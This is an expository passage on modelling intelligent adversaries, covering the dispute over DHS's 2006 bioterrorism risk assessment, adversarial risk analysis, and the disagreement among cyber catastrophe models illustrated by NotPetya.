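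The attackers may also respond to the forecast, like the terrorist in Brown and Cox's example who avoids the attacks that experts rank highest. Those experts could do well on test questions about past attacks and still be wrong about the next one.

A panel could make its test questions more relevant by asking about substitution directly. The coordinator might describe Britain's introduction of chip cards and ask how much counterfeit and remote fraud would rise over the next four years, or describe the introduction of airport metal detectors in 1973 and ask what happened to kidnappings. An expert who had never seen the figures would have to reason about how attackers switch. But researchers have measured switching in only a few cases, and it takes many questions for Cooke's scores to separate a good expert from a lucky one.

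## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and the dispute over attacker choices

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a classified assessment of which germs and toxins posed the greatest risk as terrorist weapons. It relied on experts' estimates of how likely terrorists were to make each choice in planning an attack. Reviewers objected to asking experts for these estimates. They wanted analysts to work out terrorists' choices from their aims and the defences they would face. The dispute continued until at least 2011.

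A 2004 presidential directive ordered an assessment every two years to guide spending on biodefence, such as vaccines and research. The first assessment included 28 agents, 27 of them natural and one a drug-resistant form of anthrax, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008).

### How the assessment ranked 28 agents

The department's contractor, Battelle Memorial Institute, used probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for nuclear power stations. Reactor accidents are too rare for ordinary statistics, so engineers draw a tree of the events that could lead to one, estimate the probability of each branch and multiply the probabilities along each path. In briefing slides that DHS (2008) attached to its reply to the reviewers, Battelle described extending the method from reactor accidents to bioterrorism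 as "in general straightforward".

The bioterrorism tree had 17 stages. It began with how often each kind of group starts a plot, continued through the choice of target and agent, and ended with whether anyone detected the attack. Some stages were decisions by the attackers and others were chances for the authorities to stop them, but the program treated both as random events.

As in AIR's truck-bomb calculation, multiplying the frequency of plots by the probabilities along a path gives the yearly rate of that attack. Multiplying that rate by the deaths from the attack gives its contribution to the agent's risk. Anthrax alone had more than 35 million paths, and the plot got past the authorities in about 2.2 million of them.

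Battelle estimated the frequency of plots from past incidents worldwide and from intelligence. To estimate which agent terrorists would choose, intelligence experts gave a rough ranking, based mainly on how familiar each agent was, and Battelle scored the agents on properties such as how deadly they were. It then combined the two:

probability of choosing an agent = (intelligence experts' estimate)^0.6 × (Battelle's estimate)^0.4

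If the intelligence experts gave an agent a probability of 20% and Battelle gave it 5%, the combined figure would be about 11%, before any rescaling to make the probabilities for the 28 agents add up to 100%. Most of the experts consulted for the assessment worked for Battelle, according to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the later review.

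The experts also gave a range for each probability. The program drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges and calculated each agent's average risk and the spread around it. It then divided every result by the total risk from all 28 agents, so the ranking showed each agent's share of the total rather than a number of deaths.

The reviewers thought this last step made the results nearly useless for decisions. They pointed out that if better detectors and quarantine cut the deaths from every agent to a third, the numbers in the ranking would stay the same. The department replied that White House officials had asked for relative risk, and that the division would be easy to undo. Relative risk can help officials decide which vaccine to buy first, but not how much to spend on vaccines in total. Reporting only relative risk also makes the assessment almost impossible to test. The United States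 suffered no mass-casualty biological attack in the years the assessment covered, 2006 to 2010, but this does not show whether the ranking was right, because the ranking did not predict how many attacks there would be.

The division may also have concealed mistakes. The assessment multiplied the harm from an attack by the number of attacks a group would make before the authorities stopped it. If a group that has succeeded once has a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, it will average 1 / (1 − 0.9), or ten, attacks in all. The committee found that the department's formula gave 1.25 and that a later correction gave 91. The department acknowledged the error but said it cancelled out when the program divided by the total. That would be exactly true only if the error changed every agent's risk by the same factor. The department's tree let the chance of repeat attacks vary between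 kinds of group, and those groups might prefer different agents.

### Should experts supply the attacker's choice?

The reviewers were a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. Their interim report in 2006 was fairly favourable, but they became much more critical after reading the full assessment. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) describes problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way the department modelled terrorists. The committee unanimously advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

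The National Research Council's main objection, stated in the summary of its report, was that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". If scientists discovered that an agent was much deadlier than they had thought, the assessment's estimate of the harm would rise, but its estimate of how often terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same. That estimate would also stay the same if the government bought a vaccine against the agent.

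An example with two agents shows why this matters. An attack with agent X has a 20% chance of working and would kill 10,000 people if it worked, an average of 2,000 deaths per attempt. An attack with agent Y has a 50% chance of working and would kill 3,000 if it worked, an average of 1,500 deaths per attempt. Experts believe terrorists would choose X 30% of the time and Y 70% of the time. The government can afford a vaccine against only one of the agents, which would cut deaths from that agent by 80%.

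| Government's choice | Expected deaths per attempt, using the experts' probabilities | Expected deaths per attempt, if attackers always choose the deadlier option |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 1,650 | 2,000 (X) |
| Vaccine against X | 1,170 | 1,500 (Y) |
| Vaccine against Y | 810 | 2,000 (X) |

With the experts' probabilities, the vaccine against Y is the better purchase because it saves 840 lives per attempt, compared with 480 for the vaccine against X. If attackers always choose the option with the most expected deaths, the vaccine against Y saves nobody, since the attackers would have used X anyway. The vaccine against X then saves 500 lives, rather than 1,600, because the attackers switch to Y.

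The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* compares three models that the committee proposed for calculating the attacker's choice. The simplest was a decision tree that keeps much of Battelle's tree but replaces the probabilities at each terrorist decision with a rule that the terrorist takes the branch with the greatest expected damage. The right-hand column of the table applies this rule.

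The committee's optimisation model adds budgets and a sequence of moves. The government chooses its defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack he can afford, and the government then uses its stockpiles to limit the harm. The program searches for the set of defences that minimises the damage from the attacker's best attack. In the example, that is the vaccine against X, because 1,500 is the lowest figure in the right-hand column. The model can also help officials decide what to keep secret. A national vaccine programme is too large to hide, but the government may be able to hide how well the vaccine works, which is worth doing if the information would change the attacker's choice.

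The game-theory model allows for uncertainty about the damage by drawing a random value for the harm from each attack, working out the best choices for both sides, and repeating this many times. If X is the attacker's best choice in 60% of the runs and Y in the other 40%, officials can see that the two threats are close, whereas a single calculation with average values would have shown only X.

The committee did not expect any of these models to be a complete solution, and it also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and look for weaknesses. It described the models' results as conservative estimates of risk, not predictions of what attackers would do. A model in which the attacker always makes the most damaging choice can show how much damage is possible under a given defence, but it overstates the expected loss if attackers sometimes choose badly.

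In their commentary, Parnell and four other members of the committee suggested, less convincingly, that the department's method would have dismissed the September 11 attacks as insignificant because it would have multiplied a small probability of choosing the World Trade Center by a small probability of choosing aircraft. But a defender who does not know the attackers' plan should give any one plan a low probability, even if the attackers have already settled on it. The small risks add up across the tree, so the total can still be large. The method goes wrong when someone uses it to choose a defence without changing the probabilities.

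### The department's reply

In a long response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) rejected the claim that the assessment ignored intelligent adversaries, saying that intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities and had incomplete evidence of what terrorists did. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted at a meeting in 2007 that an analyst could allow for an adversary's intelligence in this way.

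Battelle's formula partly supports the department. The formula counted how deadly an agent was, so the probability of choosing an agent was not entirely independent of the consequences, contrary to what the committee had said. But a single probability cannot show how the choice would change with the defences. An expert might give agent Y a 70% probability and also know that terrorists would abandon it after a vaccination campaign, but the tree could include only the 70%.

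The department also argued that the committee's models assumed attackers knew too much. A biological attack involves many steps whose effects are hard to foresee. After a decade of modeling such attacks, the US government still could not always predict their consequences, so terrorists were unlikely to know which choice would do the most damage. It added that terrorists had more complex aims than killing as many people as possible.

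According to DHS, a better model would use the consequences that terrorists expect, even if those expectations are wrong. Suppose the attackers in the example wrongly believe that X has only a 10% chance of working. They then expect 1,000 deaths from X and 1,500 from Y, so they choose Y. If the government introduces a vaccine against Y, they switch to X, and the true expected death toll rises from 1,500 to 2,000 because X works more often than they think.

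The department doubted that anyone could get the information such a model needs. Intelligence agencies already struggled to track what terrorists did, and the model would also require them to find out what terrorists believed. This is a serious problem for the committee's models, but it is also a problem for the department's experts, who could hardly judge what terrorists would choose without some view of what terrorists believed.

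The department also cited a simpler analysis in the same assessment, which scored the agents on several criteria and confirmed 75% to 80% of the main ranking. It complained that the committee had given this analysis three sentences, although it took up 58 pages of the assessment. The agreement suggests that the ranking did not depend heavily on the details of the event tree. It is weaker evidence that the ranking was right, because the two analyses probably drew on much of the same information and could have shared its errors.

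The two sides also disagreed about the ranges that experts gave for each probability. The committee showed that the average is enough to calculate expected deaths. An expert who cannot decide between 10% and 30%, for example, gives the same result as one who says 20%. The department replied that without the ranges, officials would have treated the ranking of the 28 agents as firm. Both points are correct, because the ranges show how uncertain the expected deaths are without changing them.

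Finally, the department asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to seek the views of others in the field, and they consulted seven specialists. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees were useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations, but wanted to add other methods rather than abandon these. The question was general, and DHS acknowledged that the seven did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment. Their answers therefore show that some specialists disagreed with the committee's rejection of the approach, but not that the department had applied the approach well.

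### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The defence continued in Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, who argued that no single method was likely to be enough. Steve Bennett had managed the department's assessment. Their article supported a formula that was already common in American homeland security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

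Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. A 10% threat, a 50% vulnerability and a loss of $200 million give an expected loss of $10 million.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt had accepted in their 2008 note for the department that the threat was by far the hardest of the three to estimate, but they thought experts could at least compare threats. Few people could give the probability of an attack with radioactive material in the next ten years, but many would agree that it was more likely than an attack with a nuclear bomb. They also accepted that attack probabilities change with the defences. They proposed estimating the probabilities under present defences, then estimating them again after introducing a new defence. This can work for a single decision, such as whether to protect airliners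 against shoulder-fired missiles. It becomes impractical when officials want to compare hundreds of possible defences, because the bioterrorism tree needed thousands of probabilities for each agent.

Gerald Brown, a former member of the committee, and Cox criticized the formula in 2011. One of their criticisms, which Cox had made in 2008, was that the formula leaves out correlations between its three terms. For example, a stadium might be full half the time, when an attack would kill 10,000 people, and empty otherwise, for an average of 5,000 deaths. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year and any attack would succeed, the formula gives a risk of 500 deaths a year. A bridge with the same threat and vulnerability, where an attack would always kill 7,000 people, ranks higher, with a risk of 700. But terrorists would wait until the stadium was full, so its true risk is 1,000 deaths a year.

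The vulnerability term has a similar problem, because attackers can choose when to strike. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 100%. An attacker who strikes at once succeeds half the time. One who waits for a day when the chance is at least 90% will wait ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time, so patience nearly doubles the vulnerability of the same target.

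Defenders who rely on past success rates can also choose the wrong defence. Brown and Cox illustrated this with a hypothetical record of 2,111 attacks in which elite and ordinary terrorists used two methods.

| Attackers | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

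Method B works better for both groups. Method A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite terrorists nearly always used it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A defender who sees only the bottom row would conclude that method A is four times as likely to succeed and would defend against it. If the new defence pushes the elite terrorists to method B, their success rate could rise from 50% to about 91%, though the 91% figure comes from only 11 attacks. A forecaster could easily make the same mistake with a database that records the method and result of each attack but not the skill of the attackers.

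### What the attacker can find out

Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. In their example of two attacks, described earlier, the better defence depends on what the attacker can find out. A has a 30% chance of success and B has a 60% chance. Guarding B heavily saves 540,000 lives on average, whether or not the attacker can find out beforehand if B will work. Splitting the defence saves 480,000 if he cannot and 576,000 if he can.

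The better defence therefore depends on the probability, q, that the attacker can investigate B. Splitting the defence saves 480,000 + 96,000q lives on average, which exceeds 540,000 when q is above 62.5%. An expert who knew the success rates of both attacks could still recommend the wrong defence by misjudging q. The quality of the attacker's research also matters. If it could only move his estimate of B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and his estimate of A's to 25% or 35%, he would choose B whatever he found, and guarding B would remain the better defence.

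Brown and Cox do not think the defender can always estimate q, so they advise choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, known as a robust decision. The table gives the expected deaths in the three cases they consider.

| What the attacker can learn first | Guard B heavily | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
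| Whether each will work (he prefers A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The worst case is 342,000 deaths if the defender guards B and 144,000 if he splits the defence, so splitting is the robust choice. However, if the attacker knows nothing useful, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B. An insurer could use the same calculation to decide how much capital to hold, but not to set a price, because pricing requires an expected loss and the method doesn't estimate the probability of each case.

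Brown and Cox describe the last case as the one with the lowest risk, because an attacker who learns that neither attack will work gives up. The chance of an attack does fall, from 100% to 72%, but all the remaining attacks succeed, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. With the defence split, expected deaths are higher than if the attacker had learned nothing.

Attackers may also learn from the forecast itself. Suppose experts put the probability that terrorists will use agent X instead of Y at f, and the government spends that share of its budget on defending against X. If attackers favor the less defended agent, they might use X with probability 1 − f. A forecast of 80% would then be self-defeating because it would make the true probability 20%, and only a forecast of 50% would be accurate. If attackers instead treat the forecast as advice on what works, they might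 use X with probability f. Any forecast would then be self-fulfilling, so 10% would be as accurate as 80%.

Game theorists look for forecasts that, like the 50%, remain correct after both sides have acted on them. Such a forecast does not always exist. In Brown and Cox's example, a terrorist avoids whatever the experts rank as most likely, so every possible ranking is wrong. The department kept its ranking of the 28 agents secret, but the committee pointed out that anyone could follow many of the department's projects on the web and in the press.

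Brown and Cox went further and argued, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, that experts predict the behaviour of foreign leaders and fighters slightly worse than chance. The well-calibrated forecasts of the Canadian intelligence analysts described earlier suggest that this is too sweeping. Brown and Cox's warning about how to measure accuracy is more useful. Ezell had cited a Pentagon system for predicting political crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation which found that very simple models, relying largely on what had happened in the previous period, came close to that. But a model that only projects the last period forward misses the start and end of every conflict. In the same way, a forecaster who always predicts that terrorists will keep using their present method will usually be right but will miss every switch to a new one.

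### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis tries to meet the objections of both sides. The analyst calculates the attacker's choice, as the committee wanted, but treats the attacker's aims and knowledge as uncertain, as the department wanted. David Banks, a statistician who had served on the committee, helped develop the method. Rios and Rios Insua explore how to use it to allocate counterterrorism resources in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*.

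The analyst begins with the defender's problem. To choose between vaccines, the government needs to know the probability of each attack under each choice. The analyst then turns to the attacker's problem and asks what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Since the answers are uncertain, the analyst assigns a probability to each possible kind of attacker, calculates what each kind would choose, and adds up the results, weighted by those probabilities. The table shows this calculation for agents X and Y, with three invented kinds of attacker.

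| Kind of attacker | Analyst's belief | Choice with no vaccine | Choice after vaccine against X | Choice after vaccine against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the most deaths and follows the defences | 50% | X | Y | X |
| Wants the most deaths but does not hear of the vaccine | 20% | X | X | X |
| Wants the attack most likely to work | 30% | Y | Y | Y |
| **Probability of X** | | 70% | 20% | 70% |
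| **Expected deaths per attempt** | | 1,850 | 1,280 | 1,490 |

The vaccine against X lowers the probability of an attack with X from 70% to 20%, so the model predicts that five-sevenths of the attackers who would have used X will switch to Y. A loss forecast needs this share, and others can inspect and dispute the assumptions that produced it. In practice, analysts use continuous ranges of aims and beliefs instead of three attacker types, and a computer draws thousands of possible attackers from those ranges.

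The government then chooses the vaccine against X because it has the lowest expected loss. The analyst can also check how much this choice depends on the assumptions. The vaccine against Y would be better if the share of attackers who want the surest attack rose above about 42% and the share who follow the defences fell by the same amount. In Brown and Cox's example, the analyst would estimate the probability that the attacker can investigate B, and would split the defence if that probability was above 62.5%.

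The method still depends on expert judgement. Nobody can easily check whether 30% of attackers want the surest attack, just as nobody could check the experts' 70% for agent Y. It may be somewhat easier to estimate what attackers want and know than what they will do, because captured documents and interrogations can reveal a group's aims and knowledge even when it has not decided how to act. But the analyst can include only the possibilities he has thought of, so the table omits any attacker who knows of a third agent that the analyst has missed.

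An attacker who cannot see the defence has to guess what the government has done, which depends on what it expects him to do. An attacker who gives no thought to the government uses X, because it kills more people. A government that expects this secretly buys the vaccine against X. An attacker who expects that uses Y, a government one step ahead of him buys the vaccine against Y, and an attacker one step ahead of the government goes back to X. This reasoning about what the other side expects has no natural end, and in this example the answer changes at every step.

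Game theory avoids the regress by assuming that both sides know each other's aims and settle on choices that neither would want to change. Adversarial risk analysis requires less shared knowledge, so the analyst has to decide how many steps of reasoning to model. He might assume that most terrorists think one step ahead and a few think two, or he might stop when he runs out of information and treat the remaining choices as equally likely. Both approaches rely on a judgement about how terrorists reason, and there have been too few large attacks to test it. The regress does not arise when the attacker can see the defence, as with a national vaccination campaign, because he does not have to guess what the government has done.

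### The department's later assessments

In its 2008 assessment, the department corrected the error in the number of repeat attacks and added indirect economic losses and harm to agriculture. Battelle had also planned to consult experts more widely and to ask them about targets and agents in both orders, since a terrorist might choose an agent first and then look for a suitable target. The results still showed relative risk. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of these revisions would change the committee's verdict.

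The department agreed that it needed to improve its modelling of intelligent adversaries. It planned and budgeted for several decision analysis studies in the 2009 fiscal year, but saw them as supplementing probabilistic risk assessment, not replacing it. In 2011 Brown and Cox complained that it was still promoting expert estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence instead of models of how attackers decide. It also required organisations applying for its grants to submit a chart of threat against consequence.

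## Cyber catastrophe models, NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

Insurers that cover cyberattacks need to estimate the frequency of attacks far larger than any on record, much as the Department of Homeland Security did for bioterrorism. Many buy these estimates from specialist modelling companies. Three companies have worked on cyber catastrophes the longest. CyberCube began in 2015 inside the security firm Symantec. Cyence belongs to Guidewire, an insurance software company. RMS, now part of Moody's, also makes the terrorism model that Gordon Woo designed.

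Their results differ widely. In 2023, the highest of the three estimates of the 1-in-50-year loss was about five times the lowest.

### Shared software in place of geography

An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by covering buildings in different regions. This helps much less with cyberattacks, which hit firms that share software or suppliers, wherever the firms are. A dentist in Ohio and a shipping company in Denmark may run the same operating system. A cyber event catalogue therefore lists technologies that could fail or be attacked, and the modeller must find out which policyholders depend on each one.

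A firm's size and industry give a rough idea of what software it uses. Scans of its website and other internet-facing systems can reveal programs that lack the latest security fixes, and some firms let modellers install a tool that records what is on their network. Past attacks are also informative, but Pain's report for the Geneva Association points out that firms may conceal breaches to protect their reputation.

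The events that matter most are malware, cloud failure and mass data theft. Malware is malicious software that spreads through a weakness in a common product. Much of it is ransomware, which scrambles a firm's data and demands payment to restore it. In a cloud failure, the systems of a company that rents out computing power and storage stop working, and so do the customers' systems that rely on them. In a mass data theft, hackers copy records from many firms, which then have to pay for investigations and lawsuits. Malware causes the largest losses in the three models and data theft the smallest, according to Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025).

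For each event, the modeller estimates how many firms it would hit, how long they would be unable to work and how much that would cost. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 firms and hackers attack through a flaw in a server program. If 40% of the firms use the program, 30% of those have not installed the fix, and the hackers reach 25% of those still exposed, the attack hits 3,000 firms. At an average insured loss of $1 million per firm, the total loss is $3 billion. If another modeller agreed that 40% of firms use the program but set each of the other three numbers 50% higher, the total would be $10.1 billion.

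The average loss depends heavily on how long the outage lasts. Policies usually pay for lost income only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours. With a 12-hour wait, a firm that loses $100,000 a day could claim nothing for a ten-hour outage and $250,000 for a three-day one. Most cyber policies also exclude losses from failures of the power supply or of the internet's basic infrastructure, so such a failure could badly damage the economy but cost cyber insurers little.

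Some researchers calculate the spread of malware with equations from epidemiology. They divide firms into those that could be infected, are infected or have recovered, then calculate how many move from one group to the next each day. If each infected firm infects two others a day and nobody installs a fix, ten infected firms become 270 after three days. The Geneva Association found that such models can improve estimates but are hard to set up reliably. The specialist companies mostly rely on scenarios, and experts judge how likely and how costly each would be.

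### Detailed scenarios or a large event set

CyberCube writes a detailed story for each type of event. In 2019, CyberCube and Guy Carpenter ran 23 scenarios on a hypothetical set of policies with $2.6 billion in premiums, as Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) reported. A long outage at a major cloud provider would have cost insurers $14.3 billion, 92% of it for business interruption, the income firms lose while they cannot work. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) put the costliest scenario at up to $23.8 billion, about nine times the premiums.

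Moody's RMS objects to narrow scenarios. Matt Harrison, who manages its cyber products, argues that thousands of programs can interact in billions of ways, too many to write a scenario for each interaction (Harrison, in *Cyber is uncertain, probabilistic, and chaotic*). He compares the problem to a hurricane's landfall, where a shift of a hundred yards hardly changes an insurer's total loss. The company instead made its event set about 100 times larger and used market-share data to estimate what software a firm is likely to run, given its size, industry and country.

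A larger event set can show more clearly which policies would have losses from the same event, but it does not make the frequencies more accurate. If a modeller replaces one event that has a 1% yearly chance with 100 variants that each have a 0.01% chance, the total is still the 1% that someone had to choose.

Harrison also accepts that spreading policies across industries and countries would offer little protection if attackers exploited a flaw in a common operating system, as does Moody's in *Unraveling the complexity of cyber risk*.

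### What 93 experts expected

CyberCube and Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, surveyed 93 cybersecurity professionals for their third such survey and announced the main findings in 2025. They wanted expert judgement on matters where data were scarce or nonexistent, according to Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk*.

Most respondents thought that a severe malware event could infect 25% of all computer systems worldwide. They expected it to fully compromise only 15%, which could be a share of all systems or of the infected ones (less than 4% of all systems). The 25% figure describes an extreme event, not a forecast of the next large attack. Insurance Journal reported that the experts would find a 10% infection rate surprising and a 25% rate "truly shocking". Another attack on the scale of WannaCry or NotPetya, the two large malware outbreaks of 2017, would not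 surprise them.

They named prompt security fixes, backups and networks divided into segments as the best defences against malware. Done well, these would cut a firm's chance of being a victim by 50% to 80%, and the cost to a victim by a similar amount. If the two effects multiply, a well-defended firm has between 4% and 25% of the expected loss of an undefended one, so an insurer's price could vary about sixfold across that range.

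The experts expected cloud outages to last hours to days and thought that more than 72 hours was unlikely but possible. Respondents estimated that losing their most important cloud provider for one day would cost 1% of a year's revenue. That is nearly four days' revenue, so they must have expected costs that continue after service returns.

The experts surveyed also thought that using several cloud providers was an ineffective defence, because firms could not realistically move their work to another provider during an outage. They preferred to spread important programs across several regions of the same provider. The Geneva Association, by contrast, had counted the use of several providers, which 87% of firms reported in one survey, among the factors that could limit losses.

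CyberCube built the findings into version 6 of its model, and Munich Re uses them in its own. The companies said the results "add credibility to CyberCube's model forecasts", but a survey that supplies a model's inputs cannot independently check its outputs. The published summaries report what most respondents thought, without the weighting by past accuracy that Cooke's method would apply. The answers on defences probably deserve more trust than those on global infection rates, because security professionals regularly see backups succeed and fail, but none has seen malware infect a quarter of the world's computers.

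The announced findings also cover how far an event would spread and how long it would last, but do not include a yearly probability. Even if the experts are right about the severe malware event, an insurer still needs to know whether to expect it once in 50 years or once in 500.

### One set of policies, three loss curves

Guy Carpenter has run the three models on the same policies several times. For the 2023 comparison, it used a database of 1.8 million policies and scaled the results to a worldwide market with $14 billion in premiums. Estimates of the 1-in-50-year loss ranged from $5 billion to $25 billion, while estimates of the 1-in-200-year loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion and averaged $25 billion (Intelligent Insurer, *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high*, 2023).

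The estimates differed more for the less extreme loss, which seems odd because modellers have more experience of moderate events and ought to agree more closely on them. Guy Carpenter took this as a sign that the industry had not worked out what to learn from recent attacks and near misses.

Guy Carpenter repeated the exercise with newer versions of the models and published the results in February 2025. The losses below are in billions of dollars, for a market with $16.6 billion in premiums.

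| Loss | Moody's | Cyence | CyberCube | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 years, worldwide | 6.7 | 9.3 | 24.9 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 200 years, worldwide | 20.1 | 24.1 | 45.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 200 years, North America | 13.5 | 15.6 | 29.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 200 years, Europe | 4.2 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 200 years, Asia-Pacific | 5.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 200 years, rest of the world | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

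CyberCube's 1-in-50-year loss is slightly larger than Cyence's 1-in-200-year loss. A loss of about $24 billion has a 2% chance each year in CyberCube's model and a 0.5% chance in Cyence's. If CyberCube is right, an insurer that holds enough capital for Cyence's 1-in-200-year loss would run out of capital about four times as often as it planned.

In the CyberCube, Cyence and Moody's models, the worst years tend to be bad in every region, so spreading policies across regions provides little protection. CyberCube's 1-in-200-year losses for the four regions add up to $46.8 billion, barely more than its worldwide loss of $45.6 billion. If bad years in different regions were unrelated, the worldwide loss would be well below the sum. Cyence's regional losses also add up to almost exactly its worldwide loss, while Moody's worldwide loss is about 13% below the sum of its regional losses.

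Between the two comparisons, the lowest estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss rose by 29% and the highest by 37%, while premiums rose by 19%. Guy Carpenter acknowledged that this might seem strange when insurers had not yet suffered a cyber catastrophe. It attributed this partly to larger companies buying more cover with lower deductibles, and partly to modellers changing their views after seeing attackers become more sophisticated.

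Other estimates are of a similar size. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* reports modelling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re in which one malware event costs insurers as much as a year's worldwide cyber premiums. Guy Carpenter estimated the 1-in-200-year loss at 120% to 277% of premiums. Guy Carpenter (2025) also worked with Guidewire on a loss curve for the United States. Their paper discusses what might happen if the government cut funding for its cybersecurity agencies while foreign states stepped up their attacks, a change in defences that past claims could not reflect.

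### Why the results differ

To find out why the three models disagreed, Guy Carpenter used each one to calculate the average annual loss for every firm in a large sample. It measured the disagreement about each firm by the coefficient of variation of the three losses. It then used machine learning to find which characteristics of the firms best predicted disagreement.

Guy Carpenter's *Under the Lens* (2023) identified revenue as the largest source of disagreement between cyber catastrophe models, followed by industry. Loss estimates differed most for firms with revenue under $5 million, because little is known about their software and past incidents, and each modelling company fills the gaps in its own way. The modelling companies also classify firms differently, with Moody's using 34 industries, CyberCube 21 and Cyence 18. CyberCube estimated much higher losses for shops and restaurants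 than the others did because its scenarios include large frauds at the companies that process card payments.

The models also treat geography differently. For cloud failures, Moody's divided the world into three regions. CyberCube had eight cloud scenarios, seven of them worldwide and one limited to the United States. Cyence estimated outages by state or province in North America and by country elsewhere. These choices produce different loss estimates for the same firm, though none is obviously wrong.

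A year later, Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) used an identical sample of 50,000 firms and the latest model versions, and this time also studied the worst years. A firm's industry and country mattered less in those years, since an extreme event would hit all kinds of firms together. Revenue mattered even more, because large firms account for most of the loss. The models disagreed about large firms, even though data on them are plentiful, because the modellers had different views of what could cause an extreme event and how bad it could be.

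The updates moved some results further apart. Guidewire wanted every extreme event in its Cyence model to be plausible, so it removed some of the most severe ones, which lowered the loss curve considerably. CyberCube decided that its largest events would affect more companies, which raised its modelled losses. Guy Carpenter wrote in 2023 that the results were gradually converging, but in 2024 it said the losses were not necessarily converging. The models did become more alike on ransomware, where insurers had seen many claims.

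In the 2025 comparison, Guy Carpenter attributed most of the remaining gap to differences in how many firms an average event affects, and some of it to how often events happen. The modellers disagreed more about cloud failures than about data theft, which makes sense because there have been many large data thefts and no catastrophic cloud failure. In CyberCube's model, the worst cloud failures cost about as much as the worst malware events, while in Moody's they cost far less.

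### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware. They hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their data. Once inside a network, it spread automatically, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. A multinational with one infected computer in Ukraine could lose thousands of computers around the world.

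NotPetya was almost certainly aimed at Ukraine, but its victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, the food company Mondelez and a European subsidiary of FedEx. It hit at least 2,000 organisations, according to Insurance Journal. *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* puts the damage at perhaps $10 billion and notes that the attack also harmed firms with no infected computers, such as those whose goods were stuck in ports run by a crippled shipping company.

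Property Claim Services, which compiles insured losses for the industry, estimated that insurers lost about $3 billion from NotPetya. About a tenth of this came from cyber policies. The rest came mainly from property policies that did not clearly include or exclude cyberattacks, an exposure insurers call silent cyber. Merck claimed $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, citing the policies' exclusion for acts of war, but New Jersey courts ruled for Merck, and the last insurers settled in 2024.

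The models of the time only partly covered such an event. RMS's first cyber model, from 2016, covered data theft, attacks that flood websites with traffic, cloud failure, financial theft and extortion. Three weeks after NotPetya, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and Cyence published a study they had prepared before the attack. In one of its two scenarios, details of a flaw in a common operating system leak to criminals, who use the flaw to attack firms around the world. The study estimated the economic loss from this scenario at $9.7 billion for a large event, close to NotPetya's $10 billion, and $28.7 billion for an extreme one.

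The estimate of insured losses was much less accurate. The study estimated that insurers would pay about $760 million for the large event, and NotPetya cost them about four times that. Cyber insurers paid only about $300 million of it, less than half the study's estimate. The modellers had the total economic loss about right but not which policies would pay. They had also modelled an attack by criminals who wanted money, whereas NotPetya came from a government that wanted to damage another country. The Russian hackers did not need victims to pay, so they had no reason to keep the data recoverable, as criminals do.

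A second NotPetya would produce different claims because insurers have rewritten their policies. According to the Geneva Association, insurers have tried to state explicitly whether property policies cover cyberattacks, and many have excluded government attacks from cyber policies, at least when the damage is massive. To apply that exclusion, an insurer would have to show who was responsible, which can take months. A modeller therefore has to estimate how courts will interpret the new exclusions as well as what attackers will do.

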